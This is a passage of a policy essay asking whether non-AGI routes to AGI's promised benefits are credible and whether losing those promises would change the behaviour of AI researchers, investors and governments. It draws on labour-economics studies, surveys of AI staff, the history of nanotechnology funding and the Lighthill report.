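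Aguirre also warns that existing kinds of AI could displace large numbers of workers over several years, even if nobody builds AGI. He thinks governments would probably need to give people a basic income or a share of society's assets. Wider use of existing AI could make a country richer without making most of its people richer, so abundance for everyone would still depend on politics.

### When useful knowledge is also dangerous

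All these alternatives are supposed to provide the benefits of AGI without the existential risk. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that anyone can separate the two completely. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is less worried about AI escaping human control than about the power that very advanced AI would give its users. He argues that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that the same knowledge can do great good and great harm. For example, quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computer chips, but nobody could have had these benefits without also learning the physics that helped to make nuclear weapons possible.

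Testing of recent AI models supports this. SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological disasters, tested an OpenAI model with the company's filters for dangerous biological requests switched off, before the model's limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model scored higher than any earlier one on three of its four tests of knowledge relevant to misuse. The model also did protein-design work very well. Filters can block many harmful requests, but Nielsen argues that other developers will leave them out and that users can often remove them cheaply.

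Nielsen applies the same reasoning to human intelligence. He thinks that improving people's brains would probably increase the danger, because greater intellectual power is the problem whether a person or a machine has it. This challenges Benson-Tilsen's hope that millions of geniuses could safely provide abundance. A few of the geniuses would presumably have terrible intentions, and the others would publish discoveries that such people could use.

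Even with this objection, the alternatives are less dangerous than AGI. An AI tool or a brilliant chemist could help someone make a weapon, but neither would create the separate risk of a machine that nobody can control. Nielsen says that societies have usually dealt with the problems of new technology as they appeared, and he fears that superintelligence could quickly uncover dangers that might otherwise have taken centuries to find. A slower route would also leave more time to prepare defences, such as a vaccine or a law on who can order dangerous DNA.

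The danger of pursuing a benefit without AGI also depends on the benefit. A deep understanding of viruses would save many lives, but it might also give people a new way to cause a pandemic, which solar power does not. The alternatives to AGI are therefore safest for energy and everyday work, and least safe for the ambitious medicine that people most often give as the reason for building AGI.

### Which promises have a credible alternative

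The table gives a judgement on each of the developers' main promises, based on the evidence above.

| Promised benefit | Best alternative | Is it credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatments for particular diseases | Human biologists with AI tools | Yes, but it would be slower |
| Cheap, clean energy | Solar and nuclear power | Yes, if governments allow it |
| Help with everyday mental tasks | Wider use of present AI | Yes, for many tasks |
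| A much richer economy | Present AI and better tools | Partly, with slower growth |
| Lives of about 150 years | Research on ageing, with AI tools | Possible, but unproven |
| A century of biology within 10 years | None | No |
| A personal AGI for everyone | None | No, by definition |

The alternatives to AGI are most convincing where people already know how to produce the benefit and need to do more of it, and least convincing where the promise is about speed. Tools might eventually lead to every cure that Amodei predicts, but there is no good reason to expect them to do so within 10 years. The case for AGI is therefore hardest to rebut when it concerns people who are already old or ill, because a cure might reach them in 2035 but many of them would die before 2060.

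Research on ageing could change this more than anything else in the table. If Wood's planned mouse experiment succeeded, many people who now see AGI as their only chance of a much longer life would have an alternative to consider, though the treatment would still need years of testing in humans.

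## Whether researchers respond to the purpose of their work

Even if Wood's mouse experiment succeeded, AI researchers might not change jobs. That would depend on how much they care about the purpose of their work, compared with their pay, their colleagues and how interesting the problems are. The closest evidence comes from economists, who have measured what other skilled workers will give up for work they value, and from surveys of AI staff and protests by them.

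### What scientists give up in order to publish

Many companies keep some of their research secret, which scientists often dislike because publishing is how they share discoveries and build a reputation. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several. He found that offers with more freedom to do science paid less than other offers to the same person. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers this way, presumably because the most sought-after biologists can get both more money and more freedom than others.

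Stern's result is an average, and later work found that scientists vary widely. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering how they would choose between a job that let them publish and one that paid more but didn't. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who wanted to contribute to society or win recognition from their peers wanted more money to give up publishing, and those who cared most about money wanted less.

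Publishing is only a rough stand-in for purpose, since a scientist may publish to help patients, to become famous or to get a better job. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, that scientists who accept lower pay because they believe in open science may go on accepting it, while those who do so to advance their careers may ask for more later or leave. Part of the discount Stern found may therefore be an investment in future pay.

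In both surveys, more talented scientists also wanted more money to give up publishing. A secretive firm could fill its posts with people who don't mind not publishing, but they might be less talented. If the promise of cures worked in the same way, an AGI company that could no longer offer it would still be able to hire, but would lose some of its best candidates. The comparison is imperfect because publishing directly helps a talented scientist's career, while believing in a cure does not.

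*A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industrial jobs cared less about science for its own sake, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who wanted to stay in universities. The companies building AGI offer high salaries and far more computer chips than a university can, so they may employ many people with these priorities. But they also promote a mission more than most firms do, which may attract people who care about it.

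### Purpose and inventiveness

The promised benefits matter more to the pace of research if the people who care about them are also the most productive. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, provide some evidence on this from two American government surveys, in 2001 and 2003, of 1,707 scientists and engineers with PhDs who did research and development in private companies. Each person rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Sauermann and Cohen compared these ratings with the number of patent applications that named each person as an inventor over five years.

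The last column of the table shows how many more patent applications people had if their rating was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between two people. These figures account for differences in experience, field, type of work and the other ratings.

| Feature of a job | Average importance | Difference in patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | 19% more (combined with independence) |
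| Independence | 3.56 | 19% more (combined with challenge) |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | No clear difference |
| Job security | 3.40 | No clear difference |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | 11% fewer |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 | No clear difference |

Contribution to society came last of the seven. Its true importance may be even lower, because people tend to exaggerate motives that sound admirable. But it still scored a high 3.25 out of 4, so most of these scientists evidently wanted their work to do some good, even though they wanted an interesting problem more.

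The people who cared most about society were not clearly more or less inventive than their colleagues, though the margin of error allows a difference of about 9% either way. If AI researchers are similar, losing its most public-spirited staff would reduce a company's output about as much as losing the same number of staff at random. The people who wanted challenge and money were more productive, and both rewards would remain if a university cured cancer.

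This is a problem for the argument that another route to the benefits would slow AGI, but a smaller one than it seems, because the surveys covered people who had already chosen a job. Someone may choose drug research over weapons research because of its purpose, then work hard at it because the problems are interesting. In that case, the scientist's choice of field would depend on purpose, even though the number of patents they produced depended on the challenge of the work.

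### What it costs to change topic

A researcher who stops believing in a project's purpose still has to find something else to work on. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. Myers studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children.

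Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topics on offer and which competitions the scientist entered. Scientists who apply for a grant on an unfamiliar topic show that they think the money is worth the trouble of changing. From many such decisions, he calculated how much money it takes to get scientists to change their research. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of his results, reports that a 30% change takes roughly $4 million in expected funding, much more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

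*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists' familiarity with a topic affected applications far more than money did. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work best matched a topic affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Even the scientists who took the NIH's money changed their work only temporarily. Myers compared them with applicants whose proposals were just as strong but who had a lower chance of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The funded scientists published more, and more of their work was on the NIH's chosen topic, but both effects faded after four or five years.

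The $4 million was research funding, most of which a scientist can't take home, so it isn't equivalent to a salary. But it suggests that AI researchers who became convinced that biology could cure ageing would rarely become biologists, because they could no longer use most of what they know. Building AI tools for biologists would be a smaller change, since it would use many of the same skills.

Students can change fields much more easily, because they haven't specialized yet. A credible plan for cures without AGI might therefore affect who enters AI research much more than it affects people who have spent ten years training language models.

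### Recruiting with a good cause

Experiments on recruitment are better than surveys at showing cause and effect, because the researcher decides who hears about the purpose. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments in online marketplaces where employers hire people for short jobs. Burbano told randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility, told the others nothing about it, and compared the pay that the two groups would accept.

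In the first experiment, the message lowered the average worker's pay demands only slightly, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have asked for. In the second, workers who read the message bid 44% less for the same job.

It would be a mistake to apply the 44% figure to an AI laboratory. Someone who accepts less for a short online task gives up a small sum once, whereas an engineer who accepts 44% less might give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

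The workers' reasons may also have been partly selfish. In a summary by Columbia Business School, where she teaches, Burbano says that even purely self-interested people prefer responsible employers, because a company that treats the community well probably treats its staff well too. An engineer could be drawn to a company that talks about curing cancer for the same reason. That engineer would still want to work there if somebody else cured cancer, as long as the company still seemed decent.

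The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested whether purpose changes who applies for a job. In a field experiment, they advertised some of the work as socially oriented. This attracted more applicants, and more productive ones, who worked harder for no extra pay. Part of the gain came from who applied, and part from the effect of the purpose on people once they were working. An employer that loses a good purpose might therefore lose some applicants and some effort from the staff who stay.

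Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested an appeal to ambition in Zambia. During a nationwide recruitment drive for a new health-care job, they varied how prominently the recruitment material mentioned career prospects. Mentioning them more prominently attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was confined to those with little talent. The additional strong applicants were more talented and just as public-spirited, and they got the jobs.

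These recruits also did better work. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that they visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings. The 2020 version attributes a 25% fall in child malnutrition to them.

An employer can therefore appeal to ambition without ending up with a staff who don't care about the purpose of the work. But every applicant in Zambia knew that the job was to look after the sick, so the experiment can't show who would apply if the job's usefulness were in doubt.

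### AI staff and military work

AI staff have reacted publicly to the purpose of a project. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to detect and classify objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. The following year thousands of Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive saying "Google should not be in the business of war". Some walked out and several resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract.

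The protest changed one company's decision even though few people left. But similar protests at Microsoft failed. Some employees asked the company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a large military cloud-computing project. Microsoft refused, and won the contract in October 2019.

Protests draw attention to the people with the strongest views. To find out what others thought, Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and published the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). They emailed about 4,000 people at American companies in spring 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. People with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply.

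In an experiment within the survey, each participant read about a hypothetical military contract that their employer might bid for, and said whether they would be willing to work on it. One version used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States. Another used it in augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Of the people who read about each project, 86% were willing to work on the US disaster project, 81% on an international version of it, and 42% on the battlefield project.

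The funder was the same each time, so the difference must come mainly from what the project was for, although forecasting weather and designing headsets are also different technical problems. The groups were tiny. The 86% was 18 people out of 21, and the 42% was eight out of 19. When Aiken and colleagues combined the American and international versions, the gap between disaster relief and combat was still too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is much less certain.

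Even so, most people who disliked the battlefield project planned a mild response. The most common was to avoid working on it themselves, and very few in any group considered resigning or protesting in public. In a large company, a colleague may do the work instead.

Other surveys also found that AI staff as a whole do not object to military work. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared this survey with another and found that most technology workers in both were willing to do military work, though their views varied with how it would be used. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (Edwards, 2022) reports that a later study by the research organization RAND found no unbridgeable gap between the two.

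### What AI staff say about their reasons

In the CSET survey, Aiken and colleagues also asked about reasons in two ways, and the answers differed. When people gave the most convincing reason to work on a military AI project in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good and 40% mentioned research or funding. When they picked the benefits they found most personally compelling from a list, they chose interesting problems most often, and just under half chose civic duty.

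The list had no option that simply meant doing good, which may explain part of the difference. But we would also expect this difference if people give a public reason when asked for a convincing one and a private reason when asked what appeals to them. The difference matches Sauermann and Cohen's finding that scientists value challenge above contribution to society.

Almost everyone agreed that they regularly thought about the possible consequences of the technology they worked on, and most said social impact was a major factor in choosing projects. But only 17% said they always knew who was funding their work, and two-thirds knew nothing about the ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense had adopted that February. After the survey gave them a link to the principles, over half said these made no difference to their willingness, and nearly all the rest said they had become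 more willing. Researchers could be just as unaware of a new plan for curing disease without AGI, which might have to become famous before it affected many people's choices.

Some answers bear on whether rivalry between countries could replace the promise of cures as a reason to build AGI. Among people who already felt positive about military AI projects, 40% said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to work on one. Only 9% of those who felt negative said the same, or about three people out of 33. Work with a humanitarian benefit would persuade this second group. If staff at AGI companies are similar, an appeal to competition with China would mostly reassure those who already had few doubts.

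The survey also suggests why doubters often stay. More than three-quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. People who trust their own company more than its competitors can easily believe that someone worse would build AGI first if their company didn't.

All these answers date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and they concern weapons. A soldier's headset harms people when it works as intended, while AGI, according to its developers, would harm people only if something went wrong. An engineer who refuses to work on the headset may therefore still be willing to work on AGI.

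### When someone else can supply the purpose

Most of these studies compare work that has a good purpose with work that lacks one. With a credible alternative to AGI, researchers' work on AGI could still help cure diseases, but other people could cure them too. How a researcher reacts to that depends on what they valued about the purpose.

People who care only about the result would value their work on AGI less once a good alternative existed. Others care about taking part, as a volunteer at a soup kitchen may enjoy the work even if someone else would have served the same meals. A researcher who felt this way would lose little satisfaction, and might even take pride in belonging to one of several groups working on a cure. Burbano's workers could have been either kind, because she never told them that another employer would do the same good.

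For researchers who do care about the result, the effect of a change in the expected benefits depends on how close their choice of job was. Suppose an engineer could earn $400,000 a year at an ordinary software company or $350,000 at an AGI company, and the chance to help cure diseases is worth $80,000 a year to her. She takes the AGI job. If she then learns that half the cures will come from elsewhere, and values the purpose half as much, it no longer makes up for the lower pay and she leaves. But if the AGI company paid $450,000, she would stay even if the purpose became worthless to her. At recent pay and share prices, many AI staff would stay for the money alone.

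If a researcher who already thinks AGI could cause a catastrophe no longer had the cures as a reason to accept that risk, the project would look to them more like the battlefield headset than the weather forecast. Respondents to the CSET survey reacted strongly to harm, which suggests that this change could affect more people than the loss of a good purpose alone.

Companies could replace many of those who leave, just as a secretive firm can hire scientists who don't mind giving up publishing. Replacing the very best is harder, because the top performers in Burbano's first experiment responded most to the employer's good works, and the ablest scientists asked for the most pay to give up publishing. Sauermann and Cohen's patent data, however, show no special talent among people who want to help society. Their sample is much more like AI researchers than Burbano's online workers are, so it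 deserves more weight.

The replacements may also care less about harm. This could make AGI more dangerous even if it slowed the work a little, because employees who worry about consequences are the ones who report problems and sign letters like the one at Google. If they had all left for biology, Google might have renewed the Maven contract. The Zambian result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that a selective employer can find people who are both ambitious and caring. AGI companies are selective, but they would have to want such people even though they sometimes cause trouble for their employers.

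A noble mission can also make people behave worse. List and another economist, Fatemeh Momeni, have warned that workers whose employer does good may feel entitled to cheat, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Someone who believes that millions of people die for every month of delay could easily excuse skipping a safety test. Without that belief, the staff who stayed might have worse motives but find it harder to justify skipping the test.

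## Whether promises move investors and governments

AGI researchers need far more computer chips than they could buy themselves, so the people who pay for them have more control over how fast AGI is built than almost any employee. Investors and governments also hear the promises about AGI, but may want different things from it than researchers do. The histories of nanotechnology and early AI give some idea of what happens when funders believe a grand promise and when they stop believing it.

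### How a promise becomes an obligation

The sociology of expectations is the study of how beliefs about a technology's future affect what people do about it now. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) used the name in the title of a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had already described what he called the promise–requirement cycle, which he later developed with Arie Rip.

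The cycle begins with a broad promise. Suppose an engineer says that a new material will make aircraft much lighter. If funders are interested, they turn the promise into a specific requirement, such as a wing panel that weighs half as much as today's within five years. Their money gives the engineer what van Lente and Rip call a protected space, in which the work can go on for a while without much challenge. The funders then compare the results with the requirement. Success makes the engineer's next promise easier to believe. After a failure, the engineer must explain what went wrong, promise something else or lose support.

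A promise helps its maker most before there is anything to sell, and it can become a burden later. *A Sociology of Expectations* gives the example of clinical biotechnology and notes that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the reputations of whole professions and industries.

This suggests that promises could speed up AGI in two ways, by attracting money and by giving a company deadlines. When Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, they gave investors a date to check. A company that has raised money partly on such a forecast has a new reason to hurry.

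Some expectations are much easier to change than others. The sociologists Ruef and Markard distinguish hopes for a particular project, hopes for a whole field, and a society's general idea of what a technology is for. Hopes for a project can change quickly, while the general idea usually lasts longest. If a university found a cure for one cancer, investors might give up on an AI company working on the same cancer but still believe that more intelligent machines make countries richer. An alternative route to the benefits of AGI would have to change that broader belief to have much effect.

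A weakness of these studies is that they tend to cover technologies that succeeded and to credit whoever promoted them. A promise that came before the funding did not necessarily cause it. It helps to look closely at a single case, including what else the promoters offered.

### How nanotechnology won its funding

Nanotechnology is engineering with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. In 2000 the United States set up a large programme to fund it, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how its supporters won over the government, McCray (2005) pays particular attention to the promises they made.

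The boldest promises about nanotechnology came from outside the scientific establishment. In a 1986 book, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost any object. Another enthusiast claimed in 1995 that nanotechnology could make people immortal. Many scientists were scornful, and some feared that such talk would use up the goodwill that laboratory researchers had earned. But McCray argues that Drexler and his allies helped these researchers by bringing the subject to politicians' attention. In 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing convened by Al Gore that nanotechnology could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient.

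Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted a large programme without the exaggeration. In 1997 he helped organize a workshop that compared American research with research abroad, and its report noted that Japan and Europe were already funding comprehensive programmes. One person involved later told McCray that some scientists had been uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided in advance that the United States was not doing enough. In March 1999 Roco asked the White House for about $500 million for the 2001 budget, and his proposal beat its competitors.

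The promises became grander as the campaign for funding intensified. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had cancer, told a House committee in June 1999 that the research could lead to medical breakthroughs. In January 2000 President Clinton spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells in size. He admitted that some of these goals might take 20 years or more, and said this was why the government had to pay. A congressional report had already concluded that private industry was unlikely to fund research with no foreseeable practical use.

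Supporters of the nanotechnology programme also made arguments unrelated to tumours. The president's council of science advisers wrote that whichever country led in nanotechnology would have great economic and military advantages for decades. Lawmakers were receptive because, after the Cold War, competition with Japan and Europe had replaced the Soviet threat as a reason to fund basic science. Smalley said the programme would attract students and support individual researchers instead of a few giant laboratories. Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research facilities in states such as his own, Mississippi. Semiconductor companies lobbied for the plan, and one participant called industry's support a "critical factor".

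Members of Congress worried that several agencies would duplicate one another's work, and the Congressional Research Service warned that large-scale applications were at least ten years away. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that self-replicating nanomachines might destroy whole ecosystems, and urged a moratorium on research. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's warning influenced the debate in Congress. That autumn Congress still approved $465 million, 72% more than the year before.

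McCray considers the utopian promises more powerful than the practical arguments. The promises were widespread, but his history can't show how Congress would have voted without them. He also compares the nanotechnology initiative with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator planned for Texas that Congress had abandoned. Opponents of the collider complained that it would benefit a small elite and a single state. Money for nanotechnology would instead go to many researchers across the country, which gave senators good reason to vote for it even if they doubted the promise of detecting tumours only a few cells in size.

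If doctors in 1999 had been about to cure cancer by other means, Smalley would have lost his most moving argument, but his arguments about Japan, students and Mississippi would have been just as good. This supports the view that promoters who lose one justification can rely on others. The loss could still have hurt the initiative, which was competing with other proposals at the White House and might have come second with a slightly weaker case.

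### What happened to the promises

*Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes the next part of the cycle, when nanotechnology's supporters had to start delivering on the speculative claims that had given the field legitimacy. The most specific promise was a worldwide market of $1 trillion by 2015, with about two million workers. In 2005, according to McCray, the main products of the research were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics.

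Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*, says that the nanotechnology market reached $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. He counts the full revenue of every product that needs nanotechnology to be competitive. This includes most computer chips, because their features are now smaller than 100 nanometres. Chips accounted for about $350 billion of his $3 trillion total for 2020. Chipmakers had been shrinking those features for decades before the initiative existed, so it isn't responsible for all of that revenue.

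Roco estimates the number of workers by assuming one worker for every $500,000 of revenue. A $1 trillion market therefore always gives two million jobs, so the number of workers isn't separate evidence either. He also proposed the initiative and has an interest in its success.

A loose definition made it easier for nanotechnology's supporters to say they had kept their promise. AGI developers could make the same claim, since they already disagree about what AGI is and whether it exists. Promises are less binding than the promise–requirement cycle suggests if anyone can later declare them fulfilled.

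Funding also continued after the initial enthusiasm faded. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 are the president's budget requests, not actual agency spending.

| Budget year | Federal money for nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2001 | $465 million |
| 2004 | Almost $1 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion (requested) |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion (requested) |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the agency authorizations in the main nanotechnology law, passed in 2003, ended with the 2008 budget. Several attempts to renew the law failed, but the programme carried on. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* called that year's request an all-time record. The request in the initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* was about a third lower, but it came from a new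 administration, so the drop may have had little to do with disappointment in nanotechnology.

Other governments responded quickly to the American nanotechnology programme. According to Roco, Japan and South Korea announced national programmes in 2001, and the European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan followed in 2002. By 2005 about 80 countries had some nanotechnology activity, partly because of the American example. American supporters had won funding by pointing to Japan and Europe, where supporters could now cite the United States in the same way. If promises about AGI start a similar race, it could continue even after people stop believing them, because each government would still see the others spending.

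### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a public funder of AI research lost faith in the field. A grant from the Science Research Council had helped to establish a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh under Donald Michie in the 1960s. Expectations for AI were very high at the time. The American researcher Herbert Simon had written in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job in an organization in much less than 25 years. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) explains that by the early 1970s the council was worried that British researchers were not delivering the results they had promised. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician but not an AI expert, to assess the field.

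Lighthill spent 39 working days on the task, and the council published his report in 1973. He saw value in research on factory automation and in using computers to study the brain. He was much less impressed by attempts to build intelligent robots, which were supposed to connect those two kinds of work, and he doubted that AI made sense as a single field. He thought good results usually came from methods designed for a particular problem, such as the quite specialized techniques that computer mapping had turned out to need.

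This is close to the modern argument for narrow tools. Lighthill told the council that it could have most of the useful results without paying for the general project, and the council largely took his advice. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. The belief that other work can deliver the same benefits can therefore help cut off money for general AI, at least when one public body controls much of the funding.

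But the council had other reasons for the cuts. It was concerned about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, both wanted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered Lighthill beforehand, although his report was supposed to be independent. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article in Communications of the ACM, states that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Funders, like researchers, can have motives that differ from the justifications they give.

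Michie's department also had internal problems. Its members competed for computer time and disagreed about who should do the administration. One senior scientist, Richard Gregory, left in 1970. Another, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had always regarded AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. He sided with Lighthill when the council asked for comments, and moved to Sussex in 1974. Michie wrote a passionate defence and asked for more money, but his colleague's agreement with Lighthill must have made the council harder to persuade.

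### Whether the cuts slowed AI

Popular histories often blame Lighthill for an international "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980, when funding and interest supposedly collapsed. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes this with membership figures from the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional society. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

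The membership figures show that interest in AI continued to grow, but not how much research the members did or how good it was. They are also weak evidence about Britain, where the cuts were made, because a British researcher who lost a grant in 1974 might have gone on reading an American newsletter for years. Still, they make it hard to believe that one critical report stopped the whole field.

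American AI had a separate funding problem at about the same time, unrelated to whether the promises made about AI were believable. In 1973 Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work not directly related to military needs. Lawmakers worried that the armed forces had too much influence over universities, a concern that grew out of the Vietnam War. ARPA had been the main supporter of the leading American AI laboratories, and it now attached more conditions to its money.

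A clearer case of disappointment comes from the United States, where the government had funded research on machine translation since the 1950s. In 1966 a committee of scientists published a damning review of the field's progress, and the funding largely ended. Like Lighthill, the committee questioned whether the research would work. Neither case shows what funders would do if they were confident that AGI would work but could get the same benefits more safely.

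An article in Communications of the ACM suggests why early AI was so vulnerable to funding cuts. A few laboratories did most of the work, they needed very expensive computers, and they had produced almost nothing that a company could sell, so they had to keep convincing a small number of sponsors that success was near. Today's AI companies still need expensive computers, but they have paying customers and can raise money from thousands of investors. A report like Lighthill's that persuaded one research council would barely affect them.

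### What investors are paying for

A cheap cancer cure from a university would reduce what investors expected an AI company to earn from cancer drugs, but not what they expected it to earn from programmers, lawyers and office workers. Any single alternative therefore matters less to shareholders when the company has a broader business.

Executives have also justified their spending by the danger of being left behind, an argument that does not depend on what AI would do for sick people. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much, and that the company could use any surplus data centres for other things. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence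 would be worse for Meta.

These remarks are also justifications, and executives have good reason to emphasize profit when they talk to shareholders. Pichai might care a great deal about medicine and still not mention it on a quarterly earnings call. But if investors needed to hear about cures before they would pay for data centres, he would presumably have talked about cures.

Promises can also attract investment from people who don't believe them. Someone who thinks a company's claims are absurd may still buy its shares, expecting other people to believe the claims and push up the price. A credible alternative to AGI would affect that kind of investment only if it changed what the investor thought other people believed. Because investors watch one another, the response could be slow at first and then very sudden.

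The strongest effect of promised benefits on investors may be indirect. If voters believe AGI will cure their parents, governments are less likely to restrict it, and a company that expects no restrictions is worth more. An investor who cares only about money would therefore have a reason to want the public to hear about the cures.

### What governments hope to win

In July 2025 the American government published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". It compares competition in AI to the space race and calls for faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and American leadership abroad. It also promises new drugs, materials and sources of energy, but presents them as things Americans will gain by winning. The president's science advisers made the same connection in 1999, when they said the leader in nanotechnology would have economic and military advantages for decades.

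This connection makes the promised benefits harder to separate from national rivalry. An official who wants the United States to have the drugs, the industry and the military advantage before China does might even see an alternative route as another competition with China.

Rivalry is less prominent in some other countries' plans. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, concentrates on economic growth and better public services, although it also urges the country to make AI and not just buy it. Wider use of existing AI could provide many of the improvements in public services, so a government with these aims would lose less from a halt in capability research than one focused on rivalry. But Britain has much less influence than the United States over the pace of that research.

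Companies have made similar arguments to politicians. Leading the Future, a political campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its organizers said they were opposing people who wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting from the country's lead in innovation and jobs. Politicians can deliver jobs to voters before the next election, like the research facilities that Lott wanted for Mississippi, but they can't do that with a cure for Alzheimer's disease that arrives in 2040.

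The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AGI has become an argument to end all other arguments. If a machine will soon solve climate change and cure disease, objections to the electricity it uses or the jobs it destroys can seem petty, and discussing other ways to solve those problems can seem pointless. On this account, the promise is valuable to companies because it is so large and vague.

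If AI Now is right, a credible alternative could matter even to officials who care mostly about growth or national power, because it would give opponents an answer. A legislator could say that solar power and ordinary medicine were already delivering the promised benefits, and return to questions about the electricity. But AI Now explains how the promise could silence people, not how often it has. The builders can also end the discussion by saying that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, and an alternative doesn't answer that claim. McCray found that supporters of nanotechnology regularly made the same claim about their technology, alongside their promises.

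Public opinion could put pressure on governments, but nanotechnology's supporters won funding without much public pressure. A poll from around 2004 indicated that the public still knew little about nanotechnology after Congress had approved billions of dollars for it. AGI is much better known, and people have stronger feelings about it. Its promised benefits could therefore matter more, since politicians have to defend their decisions to voters who are paying attention.

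If a poll found that people who expect great benefits from AI are less keen to regulate it, that would not show that the expected benefits were the reason. People who already like AI may find its promises easier to believe, and people who come to see AI as shameful may stop believing them. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to describe the benefits to some randomly chosen people and not to others, then compare their support for a slowdown. Testing the argument for alternative routes would require another group, who heard that the same benefits were available without AGI.

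### Whether warnings speed up AI too

Talk of AGI's dangers, like talk of its benefits, may attract people and money to it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has long warned that AGI would probably kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

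The claim is plausible because a warning about AGI conveys that AGI is possible and would be extremely powerful, as well as dangerous. A listener can believe the first part and ignore the danger, or accept both and conclude that the safest course is to build AGI before someone less careful does. Altman and Musk reached this conclusion in 2015, when they were worried about Google.

Drexler played a similar part in nanotechnology. His 1986 book covered the dangers of molecular machines as well as their benefits, and it helped interest politicians in a field that then grew far beyond his control. He later complained that the leaders of the American initiative had kept the excitement but neglected the physicist Richard Feynman's original vision of tiny machines, because public fear of its dangers might threaten their funding.

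There are good reasons to doubt Altman's claim. He had an obvious interest in making it, since it makes his company's best-known critic partly responsible for the company. Yudkowsky's influence is also easy to exaggerate. By the time OpenAI began, Google had bought DeepMind, and neural networks were beating older methods at recognizing images and speech. Engineers and investors could see that progress without reading about extinction.

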